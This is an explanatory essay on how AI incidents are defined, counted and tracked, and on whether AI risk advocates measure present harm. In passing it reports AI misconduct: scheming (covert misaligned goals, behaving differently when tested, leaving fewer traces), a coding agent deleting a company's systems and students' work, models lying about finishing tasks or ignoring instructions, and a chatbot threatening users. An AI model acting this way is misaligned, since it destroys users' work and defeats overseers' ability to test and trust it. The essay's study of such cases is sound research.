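# Measuring the harm AI does now: whether risk advocates do it, and what incident tracking requires

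## What an AI incident is and who records them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to actual harm. For example, a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, or police arrest a man whom face recognition software misidentified. Since about 2018, a fairly small group of researchers, nonprofits and international bodies has been recording these incidents, much as aviation authorities record plane crashes. They want to prevent the same failures from happening again and to find out whether AI is doing more harm than it used to.

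These records bear on a long-running complaint that AI risk advocates rarely measure the harm AI already does. Risk advocates are the people and organisations that argue AI could cause very large harm, including catastrophe, and press for action against it. A clear example is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. The term excludes a researcher who studies bias in hiring software and has no view on catastrophe, though some people do both kinds of work. Judging the complaint, or measuring the harm, first requires knowing what there is to count.

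### Incident, hazard, near miss and report

The nearest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out its definitions after more than 18 months of talks among experts and government delegates. For them an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

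- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Those four categories are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and a company's financial loss counts as harm to property. Misuse counts as use, so a fraudster can cause an AI incident even when the software works perfectly. Training a model can also be an incident if it infringes copyright, even before anyone has used the model.

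The same paper defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Hazards include near misses, where harm could have followed but did not.

Telephone fraud can involve an incident, a near miss or a hazard. A caller uses software to copy a young woman's voice and tells her father that she needs bail money. If he sends the money and loses it, this is an incident. If a bank employee grows suspicious and stops the transfer, it is a near miss. A website that lets anyone copy a stranger's voice from a short recording, without checking that the stranger agreed, is a hazard even before anyone uses it for fraud.

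A report is one account of an incident. If two newspapers and a court filing describe the father's loss, there are three reports and one incident. Soon after it opened, the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, held 1,174 articles about 77 incidents, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, a news item on the launch. Counting each article as an incident would have overstated the number of incidents by a factor of about fifteen. Famous cases also accumulate reports faster than obscure ones. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a single entry, already had 18.

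The OECD's terms are not universal. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition takes in near misses along with harm. So does the AI Incident Database, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain. Its editors record an "alleged harm or near harm event", and they file dangers that have not yet produced an event under a separate heading, "issues". The telephone fraud therefore gets different labels in different places:

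| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The father sends the money | Incident | Incident |
| A bank employee stops the transfer | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| A website copies voices without checking consent | Hazard | Issue |

The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own odd movement and shuts down usually does not, because its built-in safeguard worked. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether each claim is true.

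Two organisations could therefore count the same year's events correctly and publish different totals. The OECD's split is more convenient for measuring harm because it separates events that hurt someone from events that only might have. Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the standard term and planned to align their "issues" with it, but the October 2026 rulebook still uses the term "issues".

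### From a spreadsheet to a database

In late 2018, Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started what he later called a "humble spreadsheet", which became the AI Incident Database. Catherine Olsson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also kept a list, as did Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and several people in law and industry. McGregor (2021) argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that engineers had to page through links in these lists to learn what had gone wrong with systems like theirs, and that each list reflected one person's idea of an AI failure.

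The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies fund and partly govern, sponsored the AI Incident Database. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, collected the first entries. Yoon took key words from links that Yampolskiy and Olsson had gathered, searched Google for them, and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. Yoon left out material that was hypothetical or purely academic, or that involved no real harm. The database opened to the public in November 2020, and a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

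McGregor's model was aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life and an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns a crew member first, it is an accident. Investigators write up both kinds in a shared, searchable archive, so that an airline can learn from failures it hasn't had itself. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and gives the archive part of the credit. That figure comes from an aviation blog, and the archive's share is hard to estimate because aircraft and pilot training also improved a great deal over the same fifty years, although some of those improvements came out of the investigations.

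In American aviation, operators must report all accidents, but reports of lesser incidents are voluntary unless an authority demands them, according to McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. NASA also runs a system for confidential reports from pilots, flight attendants and mechanics, which Turri and Dzombak say held over a million reports by 2022. McGregor argues that people use such channels because they trust that the purpose is to prevent a repeat, not to punish the person reporting.

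AI had nothing like this in 2018. No law required anyone to report a failure, so the founders of the AI Incident Database collected incidents that the popular and research press had already covered. They warned readers from the start that the database represented "public incidents" and not all incidents. Planes do one thing in a well-defined setting, but people can use AI almost anywhere, so the editors could not know in advance what kinds of failure would turn up. McGregor dealt with this by borrowing from computer security, where a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures gives every known software flaw a number that anyone can cite. Entries in the database are numbered for the same reason.

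AI researchers use the word "incident" differently from people in aviation. In the OECD's scheme, a fire that burned a crew member would be an incident, and a fire that went out before it hurt anyone would be a hazard.

McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explained the choice of the word "incident" by going through the alternatives. "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intended harm, such as fraud committed with a deepfake (a convincing fake video or recording) that works exactly as its maker wanted. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" describe conditions rather than events, or in McGregor's phrase are "not event-y". "Misuse", "crash", "recall" and "catastrophe" are too specific. "Incident" covers harm whether or not anyone meant it, and whether the machine or its user was at fault.

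Because the word "incident" is so broad, very different things end up on one list. A fatal car crash, a faked investment advert and a legal filing full of invented citations each add one to the total, so it is unclear what the total means. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME magazine that grouping them together makes trends across the whole database very hard to see. McGregor has come to a similar view and now asks people to specify the type, as in "AI security incident" or "AI misuse incident".

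### What a raw count mixes together

Even a list of one well-defined kind of incident does not show by its length whether the technology is getting more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that any raw count mixes at least three things. One is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Another is harm per exposure, or how often a given amount of use ends badly. The last is the reporting rate, the share of incidents that ever get into the records. In the simplest case they multiply:

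recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

Take an invented chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. In its first year a database records 10 cases, and in its second year 20. Here are three second years that would all produce that doubling:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, more press attention | Year 2, much more use | Year 2, worse chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 1 million |
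| Conversations that end in harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Actual cases of harm | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Recorded cases** | **10** | **20** | **20** | **20** |

In two of the three, each conversation has become half as dangerous while the count has doubled, but the newspaper headline would be the same in all three.

In the middle scenario, the chatbot was safer per use, but twice as many people came to harm. Somebody deciding whether to ask the chatbot a question should care about the harm per conversation, while a health ministry planning for the casualties should care about the total of 200. Neither can get the number they need from the 20. McGregor's example is self-driving cars, which he describes as getting safer per mile while more and more of them drive on public roads.

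Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that growing media scrutiny of AI explains part of the recent rise in recorded incidents, and that all the world's reporting covers "a fraction" of the harm people experience. The OECD, which runs its own monitor, notes that AI incidents have been getting more press coverage but make up a shrinking share of all AI news. Measuring incidents as a share of AI news partly adjusts for the surge of interest in AI, but it doesn't give a rate of incidents per use.

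The reporting rate depends on six steps. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person willing to report it, a database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit that database's definition. Losses compound across these steps. If, hypothetically, half of the remaining incidents got through each step, the database would contain fewer than 2% of all incidents.

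### The kinds of record that exist

Five kinds of record bear on these quantities, and each catches something the others miss.

- **News-sourced databases**, chiefly the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gather press coverage and sort it into incidents.
- **Company disclosures** are developers' own accounts of what went wrong, such as Anthropic's announcement in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant.
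- **Reports required by law** go to public authorities under rules such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which reach only the more serious cases and do not oblige the authorities to publish what they receive.
- **User reports** include the complaints and bug reports that companies already collect, which McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls "incident analogues" because they do some of the same work without the word "harm".
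- **Usage data**, such as miles, users or conversations, measure exposure, and for most kinds of AI harm they either do not exist or sit unpublished inside companies.

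## Whether people who warn about AI risk measure its present harm

By 2023 millions of people had begun to use chatbots, but almost nobody outside the companies knew what effects this was having. That year Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, listed unanswered questions about it in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They asked how many people had used a chatbot to diagnose themselves and how often the answer was wrong. They asked how often AI search engines had defamed somebody. They also asked how many people were using the tools for purposes that the companies ban, such as making disinformation or child abuse images, and how often these users got past the filters. After each set of questions they wrote "We don't know." They concluded that the debate about AI's harms was happening in a "data vacuum".

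Some of these questions now have answers, mostly the ones about how many people use AI and what for.

| Question in 2023 | Public answer now |
|---|---|
| How many people ask chatbots about their health? | 32% of US adults had done so by December 2025, twice the share in 2024 |
| How often do they get wrong answers? | Test scores, but apparently no rate for real conversations |
| How often do AI search engines defame people? | Individual cases, but apparently no rate |
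| How often do users meet biased answers? | Test scores, but apparently no rate for real conversations |
| How many people use the tools for banned purposes? | Cases that companies caught, but no total |
| Do companies enforce their own rules? | Some do, and publish reports on misuse they have disrupted |

The health figure comes from one of several surveys that Mengesha and colleagues collected. In another, from October 2025, 35% of Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. OpenAI reported the same month that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of that year, and 0.15% of that is more than a million people a week.

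Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies to fill the remaining gaps in information with regular transparency reports. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the problem, how often it occurred, and how well the company's filters worked. From a random sample of 10,000 conversations, a company could measure the rate of a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations to within about 0.2 percentage points, however many conversations it handles. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in that sample, so the company would need software to pick out suspicious conversations first and experts to judge them.

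*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) criticises risk advocates. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, attends conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work) as a sceptic, and found the people there well-meaning but oddly untroubled by a lack of evidence. Salvaggio argues that anyone who sincerely wants to anticipate harm should first work out which harms are most likely, because speculation is limited only by imagination. There is already ample evidence of harm from systems that put people in the wrong category, and biased automation is an old problem that remains unsolved.

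Part of Salvaggio's essay depends on a low opinion of the technology, including the idea that many apparent improvements are tricks of presentation. That opinion looked much weaker within weeks, in November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack in which AI did most of the work with little human help. The essay's advice about priorities doesn't depend on that opinion, but it has another problem, because the most likely harm is not always the most important. A 1% chance of an accident that kills a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, far more than a certain accident that kills 500. Advocates often reason this way, but their conclusion then depends on the 1% estimate, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against.

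Together these criticisms are serious. Advocates ask governments to restrict a technology with billions of users because of disasters that have not happened and whose probability nobody can verify. Other parts of their case can be checked: whether AI is already hurting people, whether each use is becoming more dangerous, and whether safeguards work outside the laboratory. Someone who sincerely expected a catastrophe would badly want those numbers. Yet the advocates' most famous contribution from the years when the two main collections of incidents appeared is an open letter. One collection came from a machine learning researcher's spreadsheet and the other from an intergovernmental economic organisation.

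### Testing a model and counting harm

Safety researchers constantly run tests, but mostly on models. Some of these tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do if somebody tries hard to make it, such as write working malware. Others measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it, such as lie about having finished a task. Neither kind of test measures how many people have been harmed.

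OpenAI's figures on suicide illustrate the difference. The 0.15% is the share of real users who may be at risk. OpenAI also graded its models' replies in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From those grades, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave the desired kind of reply about 40% of the time until July 2025 and about 92% of the time from October. These estimates measure the model's propensity, and the improvement is encouraging. But nobody can tell from either OpenAI's user figure or these estimates how many people hurt themselves after a bad reply, or how many a good reply helped. The public evidence on that consists largely of lawsuits and news stories.

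Some of the reasons why tests cannot replace counts come from research on scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals at odds with what a model's developers or users want. The three researchers, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, point out that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Experimenters may also have built an artificial situation that nudges the model towards bad behaviour, for instance by asking it to play an evil AI. Even a flawless experiment does not show how often the behaviour occurs among real users.

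Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore looked for cases that users had posted online. Most of the damage they found was limited or easy to repair. In one of the worse cases, a coding agent deleted a company's working systems, along with two and a half years of students' submitted work. In many others, a model lied or ignored an instruction but nobody lost much. Under the OECD's definitions, such a case would often be a hazard rather than an incident. So even this project, which studies cases outside the laboratory, records model behavior more than harm to people.

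Tests have an advantage over counts because they can be done before the harm happens. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet died from a pathogen designed with AI, but a government that waited for such a death before acting would have waited too long.

### What advocates would gain from counting, and what it would cost them

The plainest reason for advocates to measure AI's present harm is that it would make people trust them more. A group that had published the falling crash rates of self-driving cars would be easier to believe when it reported that something else was getting worse. But records of present harms such as deepfake fraud are poor evidence about mass casualties, so better records would hardly have met an objection raised to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell,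 2025), Representative Zoe Lofgren and others wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that policy had to rest on empirical evidence.

Civil society groups told Mengesha and colleagues that proof of increasing harm would make them much more persuasive to the few decision-makers who matter. That could tempt them to count harm in ways that show an increase, so they are not the ideal groups to choose the counting method.

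Counting incidents might also give early warning. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the damage a model does depends on how it tends to behave and what people give it access to. Today's agents mostly handle code and data, which usually have backups. An agent that behaved the same way while controlling a power grid would do far more damage, so it makes sense to track this behavior while it does little damage. They acknowledge that their more severe cases may have little to do with scheming, which weakens the argument. A model that deletes a database may simply have misinterpreted an instruction. Better models might make fewer such mistakes, and a model that did scheme would presumably leave fewer traces, so the count could fall while the danger grew.

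The case for measuring present harm is stronger for safeguards. Developers cannot foresee everything that users will do with a model before its release, as DeepMind researchers conceded in a 2023 paper that otherwise argues for testing. Records from actual use show whether a safeguard that passed its tests also works in practice, and they can force the developer to fix it if it doesn't. When Replit's coding agent misbehaved in 2025, users first reported it on X, and the publicity pushed the company to change the product.

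Measurement could also bring advocates closer to people who care mainly about present harm. In *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper addressed to the British government, Shaffer Shane lists both groups' concerns together: software that wrongly withdraws benefits or misjudges students' exams, a chatbot that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life, and attempts to use AI to develop biological weapons. One reporting system could cover all of these. Salvaggio and the people at those conferences will not agree about superintelligence, but they could use the same figures on wrongly withdrawn benefits.

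However, measuring present harm takes staff time. An analyst who spends a year sorting deepfake frauds can't spend that year testing for dangerous capabilities. For a small organisation that expects most of the harm to come from a catastrophe, this is a poor use of time unless it can learn something about the catastrophe from the frauds. Whether small harms predict large ones is an open question. Police forces, journalists and consumer regulators also already work on fraud, while hardly anyone else is preparing for the catastrophe.

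### Evidence that favours the familiar

Advocates have another reason for caution, because a demand for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Casper and colleagues argue this at length in response to calls for "evidence-based AI policy", which usually means that governments should avoid costly commitments until the evidence is strong. These calls come from people with little else in common, including Newsom and the venture capitalist Martin Casado. Narayanan and Kapoor also make them, and hold that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence is meaningless without past data. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, used the same reasoning to dismiss discrimination by AI as not a real problem. His example ought to worry Salvaggio's side of the debate, because missing evidence blocks action on present harms as easily as on future ones.

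Casper and colleagues say that the existing evidence is a skewed sample, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what they can easily measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched it but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Openly hostile remarks about a group are easy to spot and to train out of a model, but the same model may still make subtler associations that few tests detect. Many tests of harmlessness track a model's general ability more than its safety.

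Precedent skews the evidence too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers to discount warnings. The make-up of the research community also affects which harms get studied. AI researchers are mostly English-speaking men, and those who study fairness in the West concentrate on race and gender, so caste discrimination in India gets less attention. Finally, industry employs or funds many of the people who produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues compare this to tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted. They add that a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy did not list the ties that five of its seventeen authors had to technology companies. The article later gained a note that some affiliations were missing, without naming them.

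Casper and colleagues still think evidence matters. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers do it, such as duties to document and report. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label is the second. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can justify delaying a ban, but it makes labelling more urgent. They propose fifteen measures of the second kind, including a duty on leading developers to report substantial incidents. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had enacted such a duty.

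If the evidence is skewed, the remedy is to collect better evidence, and advocates who cite Casper and colleagues as a reason to ignore measurement have misread them. The kind of evidence matters, because databases built from news stories over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and a bigger database of the same kind would have the same skew. Before the seals on Challenger failed in 1986, engineers knew that hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights. A count of near misses would have included that damage, while a count of disasters would still have been zero after nine flights.

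Advocates risk arguing in a circle if they treat missing evidence as proof that the evidence is biased, because then no finding can count against the danger. They can avoid this by saying in advance what the data should look like if they are right, and then checking. For example, they could predict that coding agents will break explicit instructions more often per task as they become more capable, and then count the violations.

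### What safety groups have asked for and built

Some risk advocates have collected AI incidents or called for sharing them. The AI Incident Database's first entries came partly from lists kept by Catherine Olsson, who worked at one of the largest funders of AI safety research, and Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that advanced AI may be impossible to control. In 2020 a large group of researchers led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, recommended that developers share incidents through common databases. The same year, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Oxford, advised the European Commission to consider setting up such a database.

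Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues gathered these proposals in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI catastrophe discuss their work. They also cited a GovAI survey of 51 experts, in which 76% strongly agreed and 20% somewhat agreed that the leading laboratories should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another.

The post is also evidence of how little work there was on AI incident reporting. Four self-described non-experts wrote it quickly. They tried to quote everything relevant from the few sources on the subject, and it all fitted on one web page. They knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI laboratory.

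At the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane urged the British government to start by reporting failures of the AI it uses in its own public services. The Centre now uses funding from the UK's AI Security Institute to run the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for users' reports of AI systems escaping their control (The News International, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month*, 2026).

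Simon Mylius, another author of the scheming study, built a tool during a fellowship at GovAI that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity. He introduced it on the database's website in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). The tool has since become the AI Incident Tracker at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), one contributor was funded by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Olsson used to work.

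Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that recruits through the Effective Altruism Forum, runs an AI governance taskforce that produced the study by Mengesha and colleagues together with people from MIT and the AI Incident Database. Another of its teams worked with The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, on *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026). They found that no operational criteria existed for deciding when an incident is serious enough to need several countries' attention, and proposed some. McGregor is also working with Arcadia on how companies can learn from their incidents without handing evidence to people who might sue them.

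Most of these builders are not campaigners. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience does fit the definition of a risk advocate, because it warns about catastrophe and presses for action. MIT FutureTech is an academic group with some funding and several staff and fellows from the AI safety community, and the AI Security Institute is part of a government. The claim is wrong about what safety-minded people have asked for, but it is closer to the truth about what the best-known advocates have measured themselves.

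### How small the effort is, and who wants the results

There seems to be no public figure for the share of AI safety money or staff that goes into tracking incidents. The AI Security Institute lists testing models before release first among its activities and mentions more than £15 million in research grants. Its Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems safe and controllable, offers grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK government. There appears to be no comparable figure for the Observatory. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists incident tracking as one of six lines of work.

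Arcadia Impact advertised its summer 2026 taskforce as an unpaid fellowship of eight hours a week for twelve weeks, which is about two and a half weeks of full-time work per person. Volunteers on those terms can write good papers, but they would struggle to run a monitoring service, which needs people who apply the same rules to every case for years.

At least one assessment written for donors has called incident monitoring extremely neglected. Its author counted four organisations that led the work. The OECD and a safety organisation with a weekly newsletter had money but many other priorities, and the safety organisation kept no index of incidents. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a volunteer-run collection, kept indexes but had limited resources, and AIAAIC depended heavily on two people. The author later joined AIAAIC, which may bear on the assessment's case for more funding. *Open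 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a similar gap in incident analysis, which it calls still "nascent in AI safety", and repeats a warning that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

People who work on AI risk say they want better numbers. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 professionals, 31 by video and 11 in writing, in fields from banking to government. Many relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and found it hard to tell from these whether a given type of incident was becoming more common. The researchers then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom they had already consulted. About 90% called the project's aims needed or greatly needed, 80% said they would apply its methods themselves, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methodology was sound.

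These numbers probably overstate the project's appeal. The respondents were people willing to talk about incident monitoring, and they were rating the plans of the team that was asking. They could also say they would use a free dashboard without committing to anything. One result is hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues write that respondents struggled most with knowing which risks are growing or shrinking, but when asked how hard it is to know which harms are increasing, 23 of the 44 chose 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 is printed as "very easy". Either just over half of them find this easy or the labels are reversed.

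In the consultations, civil society groups were among the most interested in using the results but had the least capacity to do the work. Financial firms were the most focused on current harms, and some wanted trend data to justify security reviews or to price insurance. People in technical threat modelling and AI safety testing were among those who saw little direct use for the methods. Their priorities depend on what models can do and when companies will release them.

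## Deciding what counts as an incident, what caused it and how severe it was

Many of the professionals whom Mengesha and colleagues consulted wanted to know which harms are growing. A typical question is "Is AI fraud rising?" Nobody can answer it as it stands, because two analysts could interpret it differently, reach opposite answers and both be right. They might count attempted scams or only successful ones, measure victims or dollars lost, and look at one country or the whole world. They might also limit "AI fraud" to cloned voices on the phone, or include every phishing email a chatbot helped write.

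### From a worry to a countable question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, inspired by one that doctors use to frame questions about treatments. The letters stand for Subject (who or what is at risk), Opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), Risk event (the harm to count) and Timeframe. Here is how they fill it in for one kind of AI fraud, with an example of something that each choice leaves out:

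| Part | Choice | Left out, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | US residents | A pensioner in Germany |
| Opportunity | Exposure to an online investment scam that uses deepfake video, images or voices | A cloned voice that asks a father for bail money |
| Risk event | Losing money | A payment that a bank stops in time |
| Timeframe | One calendar year | A loss the following January |

The vague question then becomes how many of the US residents who encounter an online investment scam that uses deepfakes lose money each year. This is much narrower than "AI fraud", and anyone studying scams that use cloned voices to ask for bail money will need a second question.

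It is hard to tell which frauds involved AI. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, and about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media. Counting only the complaints that mention AI misses victims who never realised that the face on the screen was fake, while counting the whole cryptocurrency category includes scams that involved no deepfake. The larger figure is about fourteen times the smaller one, so the choice between them affects the count more than any plausible year-to-year change.

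One harm can raise several good questions, because the Subject need not be a person. For chatbots and self-harm, the same researchers count conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, while a coroner would count deaths. Both counts are reasonable, but one could fall while the other rises.

A question can also be too narrow. If it covers only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a database will contain very few cases that fit and many that nearly fit, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. When near fits far outnumber exact ones, the researchers take this as a sign that the analyst should broaden the question.

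SORT cannot supply missing data. Its own analysis of deepfake investment scams reached no conclusion about the trend, but it did show that the missing figure was the number of people the scammers had approached.

### How close the link to AI must be

A SORT question still needs a case definition, the written rule that decides which events count. Suppose a widow puts her savings into a fake investment after watching a deepfake of a famous businessman promoting it. Scammers sold fake investments long before deepfakes existed, and she might have invested because of a well-written email. Whether her loss is an AI incident depends on how close a link the rule requires between the software and the harm.

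The OECD's definition requires only that an AI system lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", so the widow's loss counts. This breadth is deliberate, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that governments can narrow the scope to suit themselves. In practice, the OECD interprets "indirectly" broadly. One entry in its monitor, *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025), rests on reports from psychiatrists, notably Keith Sakata at the University of California, San Francisco, of at least 12 hospitalisations and one death. The entry describes the chatbots' role as "indirect but pivotal" and classes the whole group as an incident.

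Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, drew up a stricter test for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It has four parts, and an event must meet all of them:

1. There is an identifiable victim, which can be a person, a company, a place or a thing.
2. The victim suffered harm, or there was a reasonable chance that it would.
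3. The harm is directly linked to something the system did.
4. The system was an AI system.

Whether an event counts as an AI incident depends mostly on whether the harm is directly linked to an AI system. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase exclude this crash because the train's AI played no part in it. They include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software struggled to recognise people who cross the road away from a crossing and recognised her too late.

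Under this test, the widow's loss counts only if she would have kept her money without the video. The psychosis cases are harder still, because an annotator would have to decide whether each patient's illness would have developed, or become as bad, without the chatbot. Even a psychiatrist who knows the patient well may not be able to tell.

CSET's annotators have applied the test to part of the AI Incident Database, with two people classifying each incident independently. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* give the results by sector, some of which are below.

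| Sector | All entries reviewed | Entries that meet CSET's test |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |

The stricter rule removes only two of the 16 law enforcement entries but nine of the 15 in education, so changing the definition changes each sector's share of the entries as well as the total. An analyst who switched to the stricter rule halfway through a series would report that AI harm in education had fallen by more than half when nothing in schools had changed.

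CSET's test accepts potential harm, so an analyst who wants to measure actual harm has to keep only the cases that CSET calls "harm events". Anyone who uses the test also has to write down their own definition of "AI". CSET leaves the term undefined on the grounds that people studying chatbots and people studying all automated decisions need different definitions.

Even a careful rule works much better for tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, than for intangible harm, such as distress or discrimination. Hoffmann and Frase, who separate the two kinds, found that their annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Most people would call this a nuisance, but one could argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. Paeth and colleagues add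 that it is often impossible to know whether an intangible harm happened or merely might have, and CSET's annotators stopped trying to make that distinction.

The best approach for a database is probably to include every event that fits the OECD's broad wording and to record in a separate field whether the evidence shows a direct link. Analysts can then narrow the collection themselves, without losing events that a stricter definition would have kept out of the database.

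### Events that do not fit into one entry

A case definition settles whether something goes on the list, but not how many entries it should take up. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which some of them edit, to find the ones that were hard to fit to its rules.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, one of the worst incidents, the tax authority used a risk-scoring system that wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and treated a second nationality as a warning sign. Families fell into debt, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The database has one entry for all of this, but it could have had thousands, one for each family. It is also unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, or whether it has, so an analyst who wants to measure harm per year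 has no obvious year to assign it to.

Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem, and the number of incidents recorded depends partly on how journalists cover them. A Russian deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, received enough coverage of its own to become a separate incident. Other fakes appear only as details in articles about a wider campaign, so the editors record the campaign as one long incident.

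Some systems also fail in the same way repeatedly. A translation program that refers to a female doctor as a man will do it for everyone who types that sentence. If a chatbot invented a legal citation in one answer out of every 10,000, it would do so 100,000 times in a billion answers. The editors of the AI Incident Database have proposed calling such repeats "variants", meaning incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as one already on file. Grouping them keeps the list readable, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of the number of victims.

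The number of database entries is a poor measure of the harm done by deepfake investment scams. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the database for these scams, and it found 13 entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. Because one entry may cover a single victim or a great many, the model also estimated how many instances of harm the entries described. For 2025 the estimate ranged from 23 to 970,166. The rise from 13 to 21 entries therefore doesn't show that harm increased by 62%, since the number of entries depends on how editors group cases.

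Some harms have no identifiable individual victims. The database includes a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. It isn't clear that this left any one viewer worse off, although many people would say it harms society. The editors include such cases but acknowledge that they are perhaps the hardest to compare with others, so it would be sensible to count them separately from harms such as car crashes.

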